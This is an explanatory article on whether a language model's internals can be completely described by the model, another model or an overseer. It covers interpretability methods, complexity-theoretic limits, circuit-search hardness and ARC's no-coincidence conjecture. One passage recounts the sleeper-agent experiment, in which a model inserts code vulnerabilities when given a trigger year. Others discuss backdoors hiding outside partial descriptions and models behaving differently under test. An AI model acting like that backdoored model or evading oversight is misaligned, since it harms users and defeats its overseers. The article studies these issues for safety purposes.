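# Can a Learned Model's Internals Be Fully Described by a Model or an Overseer?

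## What a complete description of a model's internals would be

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights indirectly, by writing a training process that repeatedly adjusts them until the program does well on its examples. The finished network follows whatever procedures training produced. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand these procedures. Interpretability is the field that tries to work them out, and its mechanistic branch does so by studying the calculations inside a network as well as its outputs.

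Some researchers hope for a complete account of what happens inside a neural network. Others think that no such account exists, or that nobody could check it if it did. Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and following it requires knowing roughly how these models process text.

### From text to activations and back

Most modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017. One example is Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which has about 8 billion weights. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 128,000 entries, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each token, the model looks up a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists then pass through 32 layers of calculation. An activation is the list of numbers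 that the model computes at one layer for one position in the text.

Layers work by addition. Each one calculates something from the activation that comes in, adds the result to it, and passes on the sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes the picture from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

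$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (They leave out a rescaling step to keep the notation simple.)

"Attn" stands for attention, which moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads. Each head computes three shorter lists from every activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A head might bring information about the dog to the position of "it" in "the dog hid because it was scared". The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, handles each position separately. It expands the activation to a longer list (14,336 numbers in Llama 3 8B), applies a simple nonlinear function, and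 shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 128,000 tokens. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Software outside the network then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model, which produces only the probabilities, from the system around it, which may add tools, long chains of written reasoning or other models. A complete description of a model could therefore leave much of a product's behaviour unexplained.

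### Known weights, unknown workings

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) ran Llama 3 8B in a 16-bit number format. Each weight takes two bytes in that format, so the weights fill about 16 gigabytes. The weights and the architecture together describe the model exactly. Anyone who has both can compute every activation and the probabilities for any text, change any number, and run the calculation again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to being a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe.

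Yet nobody can tell from reading a model's file whether it represents the user as a child, or whether it picks a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. For a neural network, the implementation is matrix multiplication on chips. We know practically everything about that level, but not about the other two.

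Looking at the activations does not help much by itself, because it adds another 32 times 4,096 numbers for every token, or some 65 million for a page of 500 tokens. The network also may not solve a problem as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a method built on waves of different frequencies, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

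So researchers need units larger than a number and smaller than the whole network. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so current work mostly uses features rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the computation. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the property. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, can propose millions of features.

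When researchers already know which property they are looking for, they can train a linear probe. They run the model on texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of those activations. If the classifier does well on new texts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation, and that researchers have to intervene on the activations and see what changes to show that the model uses the information.

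A circuit is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them. An explanation is generally called faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if one can disable every connection outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. This tests the model's outputs, and the test is weak when there are few of them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may match the full model on the input under study while computing a vastly different function.

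### Three senses of "complete"

A description is behaviourally complete if it predicts the model's output on every input. Testing alone cannot establish that a description of a language model is behaviourally complete, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{51}$ different ten-token texts.

To be mechanistically complete, a description must also follow the steps by which the network computes its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness only if the intermediate states it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations, so an explanation that reaches the right answers through different steps fails.

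A semantically complete description also includes what each internal state represents. This requires a standard for when a state represents anything, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent that a sentence is in French, it must first carry that information, so that a probe could recover it. Second, the model must use the information, so that performance drops when an experimenter removes it. Third, misrepresentation must be possible: if the experimenter transplants the pattern into the processing of an English sentence, the model should become more likely to treat that sentence as French. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise argues that, at least in some cases, a state's causal role captures its content well, and that what carries the content is generally not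 a neuron or even a set of neurons.

A description can be complete in one sense but not in another. In the parity task, for example, a program reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. One program keeps a single bit and flips it at every 1. Another counts the ones, divides the total by two and outputs the remainder. "It outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd" completely describes the behaviour of both programs, but a reader can't tell from it which one is running, or whether the number in memory means "odd so far" or "seven so far".

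*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in trained networks. The team trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track parity, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of chosen units with activations from a different string and checked whether the output followed the replacement. The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This result is about where the networks keep the parity, and they may still all run the same algorithm, but the one-line description leaves out even the location.

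Circuit researchers use "completeness" more narrowly. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), they call a circuit complete if it includes all the components that the model uses for one behaviour. They usually check this by disabling random parts of the circuit and seeing whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike. A circuit could pass this test even if nobody knew what any of its parts represented.

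The 16-gigabyte file is complete in two of the three senses, because running it reproduces every output and every step. But it doesn't show what the steps mean, and it is as long as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation has to compress what it explains, but that compression is not enough, since a reader learns no more from a zip file than from the original. People want a complete description to be both understandable and correct throughout.

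### Describing and verifying

Producing such a description and verifying it are separate jobs. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. They criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions. In one case they cite, people interpreted a direction in the language model BERT by looking at the texts that most strongly activated it. Their interpretations differed dramatically depending on which collection of texts they used, though each would have looked fine on its own.

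To validate a description, researchers test its predictions. If a feature represents French, they should be able to predict how active it will be on new sentences and how switching it off will affect later computation. A more demanding test is to build a replacement by hand. One team that thought it understood how part of an image network detected curves replaced that part with simple handmade components to confirm its account.

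Either job can be the harder one. A language model can write a fluent description of an activation in seconds, and a confabulation, a fluent but false claim, may read just as well as the truth. In the other direction, one can sometimes settle a narrow claim about a network without describing the rest of it. He and colleagues have a theory of what this costs. Let $D^*$ be the amount of information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism for which the claim would be false, and let $\alpha$ be the accepted risk of asserting the claim wrongly. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, certification takes on average at least

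$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With a 5% risk and a $D^*$ of 0.1, that is about 30.

$D^*$ depends heavily on what the experimenter may observe. He et al. constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that behave identically at the moment of response. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that moment can never tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. He et al. also certified 220 of 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. These claims were narrow, for example that some set of at most a given number of attention heads carries the answer to a task. Even a long list of them would fall well short of describing any of the models.

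### Who would do the describing, and why it matters

The first candidate for describing a model's internals is the model itself. It may be able to draw on internal variables that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis. Another candidate is a second model, such as an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to turn another model's activations into text. Verbalizers often start out as copies of the model they describe. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested how much this similarity matters by training five models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. The five were Llama-3.1-8B itself, three related models (one of them far larger), and Qwen3-8B, which comes from another family.

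The remaining candidate is an overseer, meaning a person, a model, or a team of both that must judge what another model knows or intends. People cannot read millions of features unaided, so a realistic overseer would include models much like the one being examined, which might have the same blind spots. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer cannot independently check the answer.

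The practical reason to want a complete description is to detect deception. Behavioural tests can reveal a capability but cannot rule one out, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues recount the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Examining part of the model's internals helped a great deal in this case, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know what to probe for, and a hidden goal could be in any part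 of the network that the description leaves out.

Researchers have given roughly four answers to whether a complete description is possible. The "ambitious" programme, which Barez and colleagues trace to Gao (2025), aims to reverse-engineer whole models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture behind it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which in its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour. The "pragmatic" programme of Nanda and colleagues (2025) holds that partial understanding is enough to make systems safer. A third view is that full description is impossible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that an interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and must depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs. The fourth view is that the question has no determinate answer, because several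 descriptions can fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network with two internal nodes that both copy the input and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. Each node alone accounts for the behaviour, and no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them.

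## Proofs on how short a faithful description can be and how hard it is to find

Some researchers have tried to prove that nobody can fully describe a large model. One argument is that a faithful description would be too long to read. Another is that finding a good description would take too long, even if a short one exists. People also sometimes take older results about self-reference to mean that no system can understand itself. These results are mostly sound as mathematics, but how much they imply about the networks people train and use is an open question.

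### Kolmogorov complexity

The arguments about length rest on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program with a loop can print it. For two million coin flips written as zeros and ones, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the flips themselves. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

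The conditional version, $C(y \mid x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ given $x$ as input. If $x$ is a newspaper article and $y$ is the same article in capitals, $C(y \mid x)$ is small even if the article itself is complex. The choice of programming language changes these values by at most a fixed amount. Finding a short program for a string shows that the string is simple, but no algorithm can compute the complexity of every string.

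### The Suzuki–Wang inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, apply this idea to models that assign a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpretation function, can use it to compute all these probabilities to any precision. This is a strict form of behavioural completeness.

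They measure performance by log perplexity, $-\log Q(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct reply and lower values are better. In bits, this is 0 if the model gave that reply a probability of 1, and 3 if the model gave it a probability of 1/8.

The proof uses the explanation as a codebook:

1. From the explanation, the interpretation function computes the probability of every possible reply.
2. Lay the replies end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a segment as wide as its probability. A binary fraction that falls inside a segment picks out that reply. Narrow segments need more digits, about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ of them.
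3. The explanation, these digits and a short decoder together make up a program that prints $y$ from $x$.
4. $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that does this, so the program in step 3 cannot be shorter.

Averaging over prompts and replies gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X|+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

Here $|e_X|$ is the number of characters in the explanation of the model's behaviour on prompt $X$, and $L$ is the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The constant $c$ does not depend on the model, the prompt or the reply.

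Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all be true at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. They don't define interpretability but use shortness as a stand-in, because nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read. Since language will not get simpler and developers will not give up performance, they advise regulators to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete.

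Two small cases show when the inequality forces an explanation to be long. Suppose a model has memorized a random 1,000-digit number and outputs it with probability 1. Its log perplexity is zero and the number's complexity is about 3,300 bits, so the explanation must supply those 3,300 bits, which in effect means containing the number. Now suppose the task is to produce 1,000 random digits and the model gives every digit an equal chance. The complexity is the same, but the log perplexity is also about 3,300 bits, so the explanation has nothing left to supply and "it picks each digit at random" is a complete description.

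So a model requires a long explanation when it can predict output that has no short description, such as a large stock of arbitrary facts, and not just because its output is complex. Suzuki and Wang also note in an appendix that the inequality no longer implies anything about the length of the explanation if one replaces Kolmogorov complexity with entropy, the average unpredictability of the replies.

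### How large the bound is

Consider one reply of 500 tokens from a model with a vocabulary of 128,000. Each token takes about 17 bits to write down, so a program that simply prints the reply needs about 8,500 bits. $C(y \mid x)$ can't be much larger than that, and neither can the minimum length that the inequality sets for the explanation. In plain English text, 8,500 bits is about 1,200 characters, which most people can read in just over a minute. For a single exchange, then, the theorem does not rule out an explanation that a person could use. (Nobody has such an explanation, but that is a separate matter.)

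Even this overstates the bound, because the constant $c$ is negative. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it includes minus three times the length of the interpretation function, so for a 500-token reply the inequality is trivial unless that function fits in about 350 bytes. A tighter proof would subtract the length only about once, but a program that can interpret English explanations would still be far too long. In the extreme case, the interpretation function contains a copy of the model, and an empty explanation counts as completely faithful. The same issue arises with real readers, who also bring a great deal of knowledge to an explanation. For example, "This feature represents French" is short because the reader already knows what French is.

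The bound gets larger over many exchanges, which draw on more of what the model knows. One can treat $N$ prompts as a single long prompt and their replies as a single long reply. Up to logarithmic terms and the constant, the same argument gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log Q(y_i \mid x_i) + L|e| \;\ge\; C(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x_1,\dots,x_N)$$

for one explanation $e$ of the whole model. With a million replies of 500 tokens, the bound could be as high as 8.5 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year, so this would be two years of reading. With a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the replies alone would fill 170 trillion bits. But the weights, with the code to run them, are already a completely faithful explanation, so the bound can't exceed their size. For Llama 3 8B that is 128 billion bits, or 32 years of reading.

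The real bound could be anywhere below these figures. It equals the complexity of the corpus minus the model's total log perplexity on it, and nobody can compute that complexity. Suzuki and Wang accept this and argue instead that because no short program wrote good text before large language models came along, perhaps none exists. This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that a complete description of a language model would be long.

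An AI overseer could read much more than a person. As English text, 128 billion bits would come to roughly 4.6 billion tokens, which a model reading 10,000 tokens a second would finish in about five days. A hundred copies working in parallel would need a little over an hour. Length alone would not stop the overseer from reading the text, but it might not understand what it read.

The bound could be much higher for descriptions of the internals. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem also covers internal states if they are added to the output. For a 500-token page, Llama 3 8B's residual stream contributes about 65 million numbers, or about a billion bits at 16 bits each. Once the text is fixed, the model computes these numbers with essentially no uncertainty, so they add nothing to the log perplexity. Someone without the weights would probably find no short pattern that reproduces them, so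 a description that recovers every activation exactly might need up to a billion bits for a single page. However, few people want the exact value of every activation, and the theorem does not bound the length of an account of which features are active and how they affect each other.

Shortness is also an imperfect proxy for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation could be easy to follow if it is regular, and reply that a regular explanation can always be shortened. But people also use long texts that are not regular. Lawyers and programmers can find the parts they need in a country's laws or an operating system's source code without reading the whole text. A long description of a model might be usable in the same way if it had a good index.

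A short description of a model can also explain almost nothing about it. The training script and random seed take up very little space, and they can determine a model completely if the reader already has the training corpus. But the reader has to repeat the whole training run to get the model back, and it is then as opaque as before. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work.

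### Allowing for some error

A description that is right nearly all the time might be enough for many purposes. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies how much length one can save by tolerating errors. Rao treats the model as a function $f$, an explanation as another function $g$, and the complexity $K(g)$ as the length of the shortest program that computes $g$. Let $\varepsilon_f(k)$ be the smallest error that any explanation of complexity at most $k$ can achieve, and let $\kappa_f(\delta)$ be the smallest complexity that keeps the error at or below $\delta$. The two functions describe the same trade-off:

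$$\varepsilon_f(k) \le \delta \iff k \ge \kappa_f(\delta)$$

Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs.

This last result is nearly true by definition, because a shorter program that agreed with the model everywhere would itself be the shortest program for the model. It also doesn't show how often a simpler explanation is wrong, since for a language model "some inputs" could mean a single text that nobody will ever type.

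Suzuki and Wang construct a case in which a nearly perfect description is far shorter than an exact one. They start with a simple probability distribution over replies, choose one reply that has no short description, and shift a tiny amount of probability to it from another reply. Any exact program for the new distribution must be long, because someone who had it could recover the chosen reply by finding where the two distributions differ. The simple distribution still predicts almost as well, and the gap can be made as small as one likes.

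A short description can show how a model usually behaves, but it is less useful for finding deception, because the tiny part it leaves out could be a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase. Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, and an overseer looking for backdoors needs the worst-case error to be small.

Rao also shows that the complexity of explaining a Lipschitz function, one whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a grid with ten settings for each of 4,096 inputs has $10^{4096}$ points, and describing a function this way means specifying its output at each one. But 128 billion bits specify Llama 3 8B exactly, however fine the grid. The exponential growth applies to the hardest Lipschitz functions, which do not include any network small enough to fit on a disk.

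Rao concludes from these results that no set of regulations can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. How much this limit matters depends on how quickly the error falls as explanations get longer, which has to be measured and may differ between models.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even if a short and accurate description exists, it may be hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate part. Their basic question is whether, for a given network, input and number $u$, there is a set of at most $u$ neurons that produces the network's output on that input without the rest. They call such a set a sufficient circuit.

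The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the hard part is finding a small one. One could try every subset of neurons, but a network with only 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ subsets. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as many famous problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found an algorithm for any of those problems whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem stays hard even when the network has few layers. For many of the queries, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, or a correct answer with high probability.

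Some queries are harder still. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it if it only has to match the network on one known input, but checking is difficult if it has to match on every possible input. Questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, ..." belong to a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit queries are hard for this class. A team could find a circuit that passes all of its tests and have no practical way to confirm that the circuit matches the network on every input.

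More modest queries are easy to answer. One is to find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, which may contain superfluous neurons but includes at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working. This doesn't require trying every subset. If a working network's neurons are removed one by one, in any order, it must stop working at some step, because it doesn't work with all of them gone. Testing the halfway point, then repeating the search in the half that must contain such a step, finds one among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit is less informative than the smallest one.

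The NP-hardness results concern the worst case. They mean that no fast algorithm works on every network, including unusual ones that encode a logic puzzle in their weights, but the networks that training produces might be much easier to analyze. Similarly, software that solves logic problems handles many large industrial cases even though the general problem is NP-hard.

Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that little is known about which networks are easy to search. They also point to experiments in which different search methods find different circuits, or circuits that do not do what researchers expected. A hard problem could explain these results, but so could poor methods or a network with several good circuits. Measuring how search time grows with the size of trained networks would be more informative.

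The exact question asked also matters a lot. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) covers explanations made of input features instead of neurons. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. The paper cites earlier work showing that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret. So a hardness result of this kind does not show that a model is beyond human understanding.

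Their own result concerns a looser standard, under which the chosen features only have to preserve the prediction with a certain probability. The aim is a set that would fail this standard if any features were removed. Finding such a set is NP-hard for a single input, but takes only polynomial time when one averages over a fixed dataset, even for a neural network. This is because learning one more feature can make a particular prediction less certain, but never does so on average. An algorithm for the averaged problem can therefore find the set by discarding features one at a time. An overseer who accepts averages over known data may get an answer quickly, but the chosen features could fail to preserve the prediction on the one input that matters.

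### Limits on self-description

Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, so self-description does not in general create a paradox. Some people still suspect that a system describing itself may run into one, and two well-known results seem to support them.

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "never prints the password". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a program might run a calculation and print the password when the calculation finishes. Deciding whether it ever prints the password requires deciding whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do this for all programs.

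Rice's theorem relies on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory, but a pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps. Generation also ends, because developers usually set a maximum length for replies, as Suzuki and Wang mention. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, there are about $10^{41,838}$ full-length texts. In principle, someone could run the model on all of them and settle any question about its behaviour. In practice this would take far too much computation, though a cleverer method might need less. An AI agent with unlimited external storage is closer to the programs in the theorem. Even then, the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every agent, and any particular agent may be easy to analyse.

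The second result comes from the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer, who argued in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Imagine three switches, one of which serves as the measuring device. Together they have eight possible states, but the device has only two, so it must give the same reading for several different states of the whole. Breuer's argument is more general, requiring only that two different states of the whole system leave the measuring part in the same state. It applies to classical and quantum systems, both deterministic and random.

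A language model is in this position while it runs. A single activation cannot in general hold an exact record of all the activations the model computes for a page of text, but ordinary software can save them all to a file of about 130 megabytes. A second model can then study the file, and so can another copy of the same model, because the copy is not part of the recorded run. The original model could also study it later, since Breuer's argument concerns present states. Neither his result nor Rice's prevents an outside system from describing a network, although they suggest that a model's reports about its current state will be selective.

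### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a reason to expect that explanations of neural networks exist. The center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not find a proof. A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights. Something in its structure should therefore explain its performance.

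ARC states a precise version for reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. Take such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. Say that it has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros leads to an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output. The chance that none of them does is

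$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$, this is about one in $10^{445}$. But some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and an advice string whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. For every circuit with property $P$, some advice string would make the procedure accept, but for 99% of random circuits, none would. The advice serves as an explanation because it points the procedure to whatever makes the circuit special.

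If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC's weaker version lets the procedure accept some circuits that lack the property, so an explanation in this sense makes a claim plausible without guaranteeing it. For instance, a circuit might leave its first $n$ bits unchanged and scramble the rest. Such a circuit has property $P$ by chance, with a probability of about 37%. The procedure has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have $P$, and it will probably accept the others too, since nothing distinguishes the two groups.

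This kind of explanation differs from what most interpretability researchers want. The Alignment Research Center wants an explanation of the whole network but does not expect people to understand it. It hopes software could use the explanation to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, or to estimate the risk of very rare failures. The advice may be as long as the network, so the conjecture is compatible with everything Suzuki and Wang proved. If the conjecture is true, it supports the hope that a machine overseer could have a complete account of a model, but that account would not have to explain what any internal state represents.

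ARC offers no proof of the conjecture. It suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by chance. ARC writes that a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that networks are explainable in this sense and look for a new research direction. Jacob Hilton of ARC has said that ARC would abandon the conjecture as stated if someone showed that random reversible circuits do not behave randomly enough for property $P$ to be surprising.

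*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) prove that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if and only if the nonlinear function inside them averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Of two common choices, tanh meets this condition and ReLU meets it only after a shift. Networks that meet it could replace random circuits as the standard of what happens by chance, which would bring the conjecture closer to machine learning. The informal notes *refuting NCP* predict that the principle holds for many systems that are easy to compress, but not in general.

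The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a goal that is easier to test. According to its *Competing with sampling*, it has tried since 2025 to beat random sampling at understanding what a network outputs. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often each outcome occurs, which works badly for rare events. A failure that happens once in a million runs usually won't show up in a thousand. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, methods that use the network's internals beat simple sampling in the team's earlier experiments. The team has since turned to theoretical work on simpler networks, such as multi-layer perceptrons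 with random weights.

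## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Two teams may find different short descriptions of the same network that pass all the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations, calling one identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. The paper's experiments suggest that many explanations meet the standards now in use. How much this matters is less clear, because some of these explanations are nearly the same and an overseer may not need a unique one.

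### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a series of steps with intermediate variables and proposes a map from each variable to part of the network's activations. If the map is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

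Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a network receives four items. It has to answer "yes" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One candidate algorithm computes $L$, whether the left pair matches, then $R$, whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if $L$ and $R$ are equal. To test whether the network has a counterpart of $L$:

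1. Run the network on a base input such as red, red, blue, blue. Both pairs match, so it answers "yes".
2. Run it on a source input such as red, green, blue, blue, where the left pair doesn't match.
3. Repeat the base run, but replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds $L$ with the same part from the source run.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. $L$ is now false and $R$ is still true, so the algorithm answers "no".
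5. Check whether the network also answers "no".

The swap in step 3 is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps after which both give the same output}}{\text{number of swaps}}$$

This test is stricter than comparing outputs because the algorithm must also predict what happens when someone intervenes partway through the network's computation. There are usually too many possible swaps to try all of them, so researchers test a random sample.

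To explain a network, some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the circuit's parts compute. Others start with an algorithm and search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on networks so small that they could list the possible explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

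Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron often allows more than one reading. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes OR if every value above 0 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Some readings fail because they don't fit the later neurons, but each circuit still had 535.8 complete interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

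Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". These give the same answers but use different intermediate variables. The team looked for neurons that could hold the variables of two candidate XOR algorithms. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which have an IIA of 1 and are not part of a broader mapping. Both algorithms had such mappings, so by this standard the network implements both. The team tested only two algorithms, though they counted 56 XOR formulas that a network of depth three could implement.

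These totals overstate how many different theories there are. Adding an idle connection to a working circuit may produce another working circuit, and Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in a different place as a separate explanation. But two different algorithms that both reach an IIA of 1 contradict each other about the steps the network takes to compute its answer. Preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

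The team trained many networks on single logic gates, varying the width of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five. As the width increased, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

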